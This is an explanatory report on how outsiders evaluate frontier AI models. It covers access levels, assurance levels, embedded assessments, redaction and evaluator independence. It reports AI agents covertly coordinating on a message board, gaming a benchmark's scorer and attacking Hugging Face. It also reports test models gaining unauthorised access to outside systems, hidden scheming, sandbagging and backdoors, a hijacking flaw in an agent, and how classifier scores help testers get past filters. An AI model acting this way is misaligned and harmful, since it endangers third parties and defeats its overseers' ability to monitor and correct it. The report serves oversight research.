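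### From the public interface to the company's files

An evaluator with black-box access can send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also covers the model's internals, including its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). Grey-box access falls in between, and might let an evaluator see some of the activations or the probability the model gave to each possible next word.

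These terms are less precise than they sound. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count the raw chain of thought as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues treat fine-tuning as grey-box access, but Brundage and colleagues put custom fine-tuning in a fourth category, "outside-the-box" access, along with training data and company documents. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means having the logs and prompts of a deployed system but no view of the model's internals. A reader who learns only that an evaluator had "grey-box access" therefore learns very little. It is more useful to list each kind of access separately:

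| Access | Claims it can support | Claims it cannot support | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What the product does for customers, with its safeguards on | What the model could do if the safeguards failed | METR's November 2026 measurements of public models |
| Pre-release interface | How one checkpoint performs before customers get the model | That the released version performs the same way | METR's four weeks with GPT-5 in 2025 |
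| Model without safeguards | How much ability a misuser would find behind the safeguards | That the safeguards work | AISI's July 2026 tests of Mythos 5 |
| Full chain of thought | Whether a failure looks like a refusal, a mistake or deliberate underperformance | That the model has no aims it leaves unwritten | METR's reading of raw reasoning from four companies' models in early 2026 |
| Fine-tuning | That an ability stays absent even after training on the task | That no better training method would bring it out | None for outside evaluators of closed models by January 2026, as far as Brundage and colleagues knew |
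| Weights and activations | Whether the model contains hidden behaviours or signs of deception that prompts miss | That finding no such signs means there are none | CAISI's 2026 tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it ran on cloud servers itself |
| Training data and records | What the model learned from and what its training rewarded | That the records are complete | OpenAI's November 2026 agreement to give Apollo reinforcement learning records |
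| Staff and governance documents | Whether the company follows its own procedures | What the model can do | METR's interviews with about 15 Anthropic staff in 2026 |

Customers' access is poor for measuring a model's abilities, partly because of the safeguards and partly because limits on the number of requests may leave too few runs for a firm result. Evaluators need a different kind of help to test the safeguards themselves. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers, along with the classifiers' scores and details of known weaknesses. Testers who see the scores can tell whether a new wording came closer to getting through, so they can find weak points much faster than an ordinary attacker, who sees only that a filter blocked the request.

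Seeing the model's probabilities can save even more work. Suppose a model in a multiple-choice scenario picks the harmful option once in 1,000 times. An evaluator who sees only its answers needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this happen at all. An evaluator who sees the probabilities can read the 0.1% off a single run. (The saving is smaller if the model reasons at length before answering, since each line of reasoning may lead to a different probability.)

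White-box access can reveal things that no practical number of prompts would. A backdoor might respond only to one phrase of three unrelated words. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion such phrases, so an evaluator who can only prompt the model will probably never find the right one. With white-box access, an evaluator can change the model's activations directly and see how it responds. Charnock and colleagues report that such methods have been the most useful for uncovering harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging in open models, but that by January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed one.

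Documents mostly help an evaluator interpret results. A low score on pathogen questions is more convincing if the developer can show that it removed most of the relevant material from the training data. A developer may instead give only a yes-or-no answer, as when OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The full internal reports would have been far more informative. They could show, for example, whether a developer tested a model only with its safeguards on, which makes the model look safer than it would be after a jailbreak.

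### A week with the model

Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before their release in 2025. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out how to meet duties under the EU AI Act, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. METR had four weeks with GPT-5, or about 20 business days, and Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given an evaluator more time.

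A week is very little time to evaluate a model. AISI needs one to two weeks for its lightest round of automated tests, and METR needs at least as long to measure a time horizon. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build suitable agent software or rerun tests that went wrong, so they find only the obvious problems. In an extreme case, Apollo decided not to assess Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it thought necessary would have taken too long.

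Extra documents don't help much when an evaluator is short of time, because the evaluator can't stop to read them. Deeper access to the model can help a little. For example, an evaluator who can see the model's output probabilities needs fewer runs.

The drawback of starting earlier is that the developer may still be changing the model. Apollo found unusually frequent deception in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4, but this could not establish how the released version would behave. Reassuring results can go out of date in the same way, as Mythos Preview's failure on AISI's Cooling Tower range did within about a month.

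The model may change during the test. Brundage and colleagues mention updates that invalidate earlier results, and providers that switch to a weaker or compressed version without telling anyone when their servers are overloaded. Suppose the intended model solves 50% of a set of tasks and the substitute solves 20%. If 30% of the runs go to the substitute, the evaluator will measure 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%. An inability argument would then rest on a score that is too low, and the evaluator could not tell this from the results.

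After release, the developer can change how the product behaves without changing the checkpoint, by connecting a new tool, rewriting the system prompt or relaxing a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. They also suggest that auditors develop statistical signatures of a model. For example, an auditor could send the same prompts to the tested model and the public one and compare how often each answer comes up.

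### What the evaluator takes on trust

An evaluator has to take some things on the developer's word, however good its access. Brundage and colleagues use this reliance to define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which indicate how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; interface access to several versions, chain of thought, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | The company's statements, largely at face value |
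| AAL-2 | Months at least; grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing power, interviews across the company | Negligence, cherry-picked results, policies that staff do not follow | That the areas it sampled are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving it |
| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
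| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has a wholly new way around the checks or the cryptography behind them |

By a very rough estimate, an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels cost several million dollars a year.

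In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues rated the best existing practice AAL-1 and counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first audits to reach that level. As far as they knew, even the evaluators given the most access had received only interface access, some chains of thought, model versions without refusals, limited documents, private attestations and one staff interview. An evaluator with so little access depends heavily on what the company says. For example, Anthropic first gave METR a mistaken answer about training pressure, and the error came to light because the company looked again, not because METR had records that contradicted the answer.

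An audit at this level also covers only one system. Developers run many others, including research models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor might correctly find that the main product is well controlled and never learn that the same developer runs a riskier system.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible because they require the auditor to rule out things the company might be hiding. To show that there was no secret training run, auditors must account for the company's computing power. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and its declared projects explain the use of 97,000. The other 3,000 might be broken, idle or training an undeclared model. Auditors would need records that tie each declared project to the chips that ran it, with cryptographic proof that nobody had altered the records. For AAL-4, they would also have to check the hardware, even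 taking apart sample chips to look for tampering. Tools like these were not ready for use across a whole company.

The organisational demands are also heavy, since AAL-3 needs several auditors who are engaged for years, paid by someone other than the company and free to examine any decision. Brundage and colleagues thought that, with early investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though they were very unsure. One use they had in mind was checking an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims. Some of the paper's contributors have an interest in demand for such audits because they work at organisations that could carry them out, including METR and Apollo, but the limits the paper describes at AAL-1 are real.

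### The level reached by late 2026

They expected AAL-2 to become achievable by mid-2026. Ordinary pre-release testing did not reach that level. AISI, for example, tested versions of the Astra models without cyber safeguards, a form of access AAL-1 already includes, and examined only what the models could do.

METR had more access at some companies. Its *Progress Report* (2026) calls the access it had for its Frontier Risk Report "unprecedented". Its later assessment at Anthropic was typical of AAL-2 in its length, staff interviews and use of private data. But some topics were off limits, and the assessment was about the pace of research. It was not designed to show whether Anthropic follows its release procedures or whether the models it sells match the ones it tests.

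Apollo's pilot at OpenAI could reach AAL-2 on subversion if OpenAI supplies enough of the training records, but the two were still arguing about this in December. The best arrangements of late 2026 therefore seem to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2, with AAL-2 attainable only for single questions. None comes close to AAL-3, because even an evaluator with employee-like access cannot examine whatever it likes.

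### Why developers hold back

Developers worry most about losing the weights, since a thief could run the model without safeguards. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) cite this case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

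Trade secrets can leak in less obvious ways. Charnock and colleagues point out that word probabilities, which help evaluators, also let researchers work out details of a model's size and architecture. An evaluator who works with several developers might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Test records are also sensitive because they may contain working jailbreaks or details about pathogens.

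A model without safeguards can also act against real targets during a test, as in AISI's July 2026 incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude models reached the internet while using a third party's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards, and a configuration mistake in the environment gave them internet access.

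Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reports two of its own security incidents. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the credential that lets software use a model. The attacker then used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

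METR was slow to notice because its own tests use models heavily and because staff were used to frequent spurious errors from pre-release models. The developer had also donated the credits, so METR wasn't running up a bill.

In early May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models began probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff into giving up their login details. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database of test results, where it had also mistakenly put some data from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or read anything private.

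This account comes from METR, though an outside security firm checked its findings about the March theft. The stolen key worked only for public models, because the researcher had no access to sensitive ones. The theft therefore supports keeping sensitive work separate more than it supports refusing evaluators access altogether. The May exposure is more worrying, because the separation had failed and METR learned of it from a stranger. METR has since hired a security lead and moved its public services away from its internal systems.

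### Which access is dangerous, and how to make it safer

Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access adds to each security risk. "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access. Part of their matrix looks like this:

| Access | Theft of the model | Learning how to rebuild it | Tampering with it | Getting past its safeguards | Accidental leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
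| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Medium | Low | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading weights and activations | High | Medium | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing weights or activations | Medium | Not applicable | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

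Hurel and colleagues conclude that the power to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access, but that every kind carries some risk. Stolen credentials and accounts that stay open after a project ends increase all of these risks. The risk ratings draw on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, as well as published research and incidents. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the work.

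The matrix is useful for choosing precautions, but it can make deep access look more dangerous than it has to be. It puts reading weights and reading activations in one row, although an evaluator can study activations through an interface without holding the weights. It also counts fine-tuning as changing the model, although an evaluator can fine-tune a separate copy on the developer's servers that customers never use. This probably explains why Charnock and colleagues reach a milder conclusion, that grey-box access, including fine-tuning, is unlikely to pose significant security risks and is "clearly within reach" for developers.

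Developers can share confidential documents with evaluators the way companies do in mergers, where a buyer has to inspect a rival's secrets before the deal is certain. A small "clean team" reads them in a closed room or on an isolated computer system, and its members stay out of decisions in which the knowledge would give them an unfair advantage. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI auditors, with monitored laptops or work on the company's premises. They argue that auditors should also keep their tests secret from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model to pass them.

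Privacy-preserving technologies are designed to provide both kinds of secrecy. In a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, the developer's model can run on the evaluator's questions without either side seeing the other's material. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried this with PySyft, a software framework from the organisation OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about its model or data without revealing either. Charnock and colleagues say such tools probably need to become more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale. For now, an evaluator who needs to study the internals of a full-size closed model would have to do so on the developer's servers or premises.

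## Evaluators inside the companies and their right to publish

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get nearly the same access as an employee to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers start hosting such assessments now. It focuses mainly on the AI that companies use in their own work, to write code, run experiments and train other models. The danger an agent poses inside a company depends on its permissions and on how well the company monitors it, and evaluators can't measure either by testing the model over the internet.

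### What evaluators gain by working on site

Evaluators inside a company can check its systems, its records and what its staff tell them against one another. Suppose that, according to the records, monitors read everything the company's agents do, but an engineer mentions a tool that the monitors don't cover. The evaluators can have an agent use that tool and see whether anyone gets an alert. A remote evaluator would probably have only the inaccurate records.

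On-site evaluators can also follow a model through training. Charnock and colleagues warn that scheming can become more common during training and then become hidden, because the model learns to describe its reasoning in innocent terms. A test of the finished model would miss this. An evaluator with earlier checkpoints could see the behaviour increase and look for the training data that caused it. For example, OpenAI's o3 model mentioned being tested about 2% of the time early in one stage of training and more than 20% later.

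Working on site can be safer for the developer too. Remote evaluators need login details that work over the internet, which attackers can steal. On site, evaluators can use company laptops in a locked room and take nothing away.

In return, the developer gives up some control over what evaluators learn. They may overhear conversations unrelated to the assessment, and employees may tell them about concerns they have never raised with management. That is a risk for the company but a considerable benefit for anyone judging its safety case. To protect trade secrets, Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators agree not to join a competitor for some time afterwards. The company's own engineers may be free to join one immediately, so evaluators could pose less risk in this respect.

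### Seven questions to settle first

Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that a developer and an evaluator have to answer before they begin:

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what those agents can do; model alignment | At least these three |
| How to gather information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
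| How long to stay | A fixed period; until the work is finished; continuously | Continuously |
| When to investigate | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | Add a targeted investigation after any serious incident or major change |
| What terms to agree | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Settle all four in advance |
| What to publish | Nothing; a statement that the assessment took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
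| Where to take serious concerns | No set route; a senior safety employee; the board; a government body | The senior employee first, then the board, with government as a later addition |

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because companies keep changing their models, monitors and permissions. A fixed assessment ends on the agreed date even if the evaluators have just found something odd. If the developer decides when to invite evaluators, it may do so when it expects a good result. Other industries already have permanent inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations at least two at each nuclear plant. But evaluators who spend years among the same people may grow reluctant to criticise them, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings from time to time.

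A continuous presence also makes escalation more useful. If evaluators report a fault and then leave, they may not know until their next visit whether anyone fixed it. The recommended route starts with a named senior employee who must answer for the company's response, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Otherwise, a team might deal quietly with criticism of its own work. If that fails, the evaluators could go to the board or a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. These people have the authority to act, but they might still decide to do nothing.

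### Six days at OpenAI

In March 2026, a METR evaluator spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. The next embedded assessment came after a real attack.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a known software flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They were looking for ways to cheat, and seem to have attacked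 Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI first invited the three of them for two days. They had questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, so it invited them back twice, for six days in all.

The extra visits improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. These could show how agents carried out the attack, but not how typical those agents were. On the last visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a search for any agent that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well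 over 95% of the relevant messages.

The evaluators could read the agents' raw chains of thought, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure, so they had to ask OpenAI for data. They also could not query the main model involved, an unreleased model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

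Without access to the model, the evaluators could not put it back in the same situation and change one detail at a time, as AISI did with Mythos 5 after its own incident. The agreed scope also left out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were any good. OpenAI also chose the dates covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the later part of an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

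The report is therefore strong evidence of what happened on those dates. It shows that running OpenAI's agents separately did not stop them from coordinating, but it can't support a claim that OpenAI has since solved the problem.

The investigators also had far more material than they could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged two million and a person could read 20,000 an hour, reading all 1,300 or so transcripts once would take about 130,000 hours, or 65 working years. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. In Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt describes the model's output as often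 wrong or overconfident. Better access does not solve this problem and may make it worse by giving evaluators more to read.

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and said this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

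### What each company agreed to

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk assessment teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access".

The details were harder to agree on. According to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both companies wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, and on 15 October it announced that six METR employees had started working inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval.

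Anthropic is developing a three-tier system for evaluators. Those in the first tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, which has commercial ties to Anthropic.

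OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announces work with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a research lab that studies how AI systems behave. The table compares the two companies' terms. Dashes mark terms left out of the comparison.

| Arrangement | Scope | Length | Access to staff | Redaction | Veto | What evaluators may say about withheld material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
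| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | One review | – | – | Yes | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second tier | Wider than the first tier | – | – | Yes | No | May challenge redactions in public |
| Anthropic, top tier (METR) | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Ongoing | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Narrow categories, such as customer data | No | May describe redactions and dispute them, without revealing the content |
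| OpenAI and Apollo | Subversion in training, tests and internal use | Four months | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking in depth to others | Confidential material, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Partial, over what staff say | May explain how redactions limit its conclusions |
| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | – | – | – | – |
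| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Approved researchers | Results for models used only inside OpenAI | – | – |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | – | – | – | – | – |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the closest to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* says the company encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, but details of the models' architecture are off limits. METR relied on OpenAI's assurances about architecture in 2025, and it may have to rely on Anthropic's too.

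At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, and it gets samples of checkpoints, training records and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its work is probably closer to technical help for OpenAI than to an outside check.

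Apollo is to publish two reports and may state publicly the conditions and limits of its work. But thezvi quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, but OpenAI won't attest to this and Apollo can't find it in the records, Apollo can't report that the monitor was off. It can still say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

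The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be mistaken and an evaluator shouldn't publish rumours. But conversations are most useful for learning what the records omit, and Apollo would struggle to confirm those facts without OpenAI's help.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics soon compared these terms with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. thezvi adds that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

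Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also said the company was retreating from the promise, and argued that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. According to thezvi, the three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation, and the stated reason for their dismissal was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration.

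One of the three, Mikita Balesni, described seeing outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, thezvi thinks they could discourage other employees from sharing information with evaluators. If so, a lack of complaints in interviews would be weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

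OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI plans further assessments after this first phase and presents the work as part of its commitments under the White House Accord.

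The critics are right that the pilots fall short of the promise. An employee can normally talk to colleagues without involving the company first, and doesn't have to leave after six weeks. Still, the pilots include access that evaluators rarely had before, such as training checkpoints and monitoring records. OpenAI's claim that this is only a first phase will be easier to judge in 2027. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks early that year, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI also has a preliminary agreement with METR for a broader assessment of its monitors, but the two haven't settled its scope.

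In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs also criticizes Anthropic's terms. He says that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab and will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. His concern is reasonable, given how much three investigators had to leave to AI agents at OpenAI. Six people could investigate a few questions well, but they are unlikely to notice everything that goes wrong at a company of Anthropic's size.

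### A conclusion without its evidence

Suppose evaluators plant 200 attempts at misbehaviour among a company's agents, 160 of them crude and 40 subtle. The monitors catch 158 of the crude attempts and 22 of the subtle ones, or 90% overall. The evaluators think current models could rarely manage a subtle attempt, so they conclude that the monitoring is adequate.

A reader who sees these figures might disagree, because the monitors miss 45% of subtle attempts and the next model may be better at those. But the company has a good reason to redact the breakdown, which would help anyone trying to get past the monitors. The public report would then contain the claim that the monitoring is adequate, but not the evidence that might lead readers to reject it. Readers couldn't check the argument either, because it depends on the difference between crude and subtle attempts.

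The right to explain redactions helps only a little. The evaluators could write that the missing figures were important to their conclusion. Readers would then know to be cautious, but not why. If the evaluators wrote that the monitors did much worse on subtle attempts, they would reveal what the company wanted to protect. METR had a similar problem with the redactions to its assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research.

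In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She thinks that companies' current statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. She therefore argues that evaluators should spend less time checking claims in a safety case and more time producing evidence, as scientists do. Outsiders would have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but could form their own view of what the evidence means.

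Cotra expects three benefits:

- Companies would learn about each other's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which is hard to arrange in private between competitors.
- Outside scientists could help to set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but have much less to gain than company employees from moving fast.
- Readers could tell good evaluators from bad ones, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

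The companies mainly object that the details could expose trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the same information can be both crucial intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. The objection applies to Cotra's first benefit, because a description detailed enough for a competitor to copy a safety method may also reveal how the company trains its models.

Assessments also carry legal risks. Charnock and colleagues point out that a US court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments are voluntary, a company that invites evaluators in takes on risks that a competitor can avoid by refusing, so demands for full publication could lead to fewer assessments.

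A company has a strong case for keeping its training methods and unfixed weaknesses secret. It has a much weaker case for withholding past incidents, faults it has already fixed, and findings on whether staff followed its own rules. Publishing these might embarrass the company but would seldom help a competitor build a better model.

Cotra accepts that full openness isn't possible. The Hugging Face report describes its methods in an appendix, but the investigators didn't publish their code or the prompts they gave their AI agents. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the report's findings about as well as she can. That seems fair for the messages the report quotes, but less so for the general patterns. The investigators relied on AI agents to find many of those patterns, and readers can't check how well the agents did.

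A limited alternative to publication is to show the evidence to a government body. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could send it a largely unredacted report if they find a very serious problem and the company doesn't deal with it. Officials could then examine the evidence and might be able to order the company to act. Everyone else would still have to rely on the officials' judgement, as with a classified test.

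## Independence: money, appointment and law

When a company redacts the evidence for a finding, readers have to judge the evaluators instead, including whether anyone could have pressured them. A developer can pressure an evaluator by paying it, choosing it over a stricter rival, cutting off its access to models, or hiring its staff. An evaluator that is free of one of these pressures may still be badly exposed to another.

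*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers and models. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests themselves, and keep doing so over time. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report and is never given another model to test meets the first requirement but can't continue the work.

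| Body | Who pays | Who decides that it tests a model | Who can cut off access | Staff ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK government | AISI, if the developer agrees | Developers; for American models, also the US government | Its chief scientist came from Google DeepMind |
| CAISI | US government | CAISI, if the developer agrees | Developers, except for open-weight models | Its first director moved to Anthropic |
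| AI Verify | Singapore government | Companies that want their products tested | Those companies | Outside firms do much of the testing, so their ties matter more |
| METR | Donors, with free tokens from developers | METR and the developer | Developers | Shares a research centre with some AI company staff |
| Apollo | Clients, investors and some philanthropy | Apollo and the developer | Developers | Removes staff from work on companies in which they have a financial interest |

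### Who pays

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it declines donations from employees of frontier developers. Most of its money comes from philanthropy. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR, its share of the $38 million donors gave to a joint project with the research organisation RAND. A small part of METR's income comes from the European AI Office, which it advises on assessing loss-of-control risks.

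METR accepts so many free tokens from developers that a thief who got into one of its servers in March 2026 was able to use about $600,000 worth in three weeks. METR has admitted that free usage and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

Refusing payment also makes it harder for an evaluator to hire. Elizabeth Barnes of METR says that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on the details of how they train their models. METR therefore needs people who could work at those companies, and has to compete with the companies to hire them.

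Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge for their work, as they do in larger and older industries. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says the organization generally asks for a fair market price. Apollo won't accept payment that depends on the result, or unrelated grants or investments from companies it evaluates.

These rules became more important in January 2026, when Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits and has a stated public purpose. It raised money from investors to build products, starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents (Apollo Research, 2026). In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo is assessing whether OpenAI's monitors would notice subversion. Apollo could sell its tools to a company whose monitoring it also assesses, because the published rules bar grants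 and investments from such a company but not sales to it.

Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and can put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, holds that seat. He can object to a conflict of interest, but the other two directors can outvote him.

The state institutes don't need developers' money, but the governments that pay them have their own interests. CAISI has to test American technology and also defend it against foreign regulation, and Singapore wants its testing programme to help companies adopt AI. AI Verify's founding members, which include Google, IBM and Microsoft, also help set its direction.

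### Who chooses the evaluator and who can shut it out

In a voluntary assessment, a developer can decline to work with an evaluator it finds too strict. In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the outside teams that work on its models, according to Mother Jones. A company has good reason to vet people who will see its secrets, but this power would also let it exclude a known critic.

A developer can quietly punish an evaluator for a critical report by leaving it out next time. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may lead evaluators to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access. The risk of exclusion also makes it hard for evaluators to refuse poor terms. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but, according to NPR, got four. Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

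SecureBio disclosed the shortfall under AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, SecureBio and five other groups founded in December 2025. The standard's minimum conditions are open-ended access to query the model, enough computing power to explore, enough time, and evaluator control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, five times what SecureBio got. The disclosure helped readers judge how much weight to give the result, but the standard didn't get SecureBio more time.

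Government evaluators are in a similar position. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes its agreements with both institutes as voluntary. OpenAI has benefited from these agreements. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Combined with a hijacking attack, the flaws let an attacker take control of that computer about half the time. Developers welcome reports of flaws they can fix, but they may be less willing to invite back an institute whose findings would delay a release.

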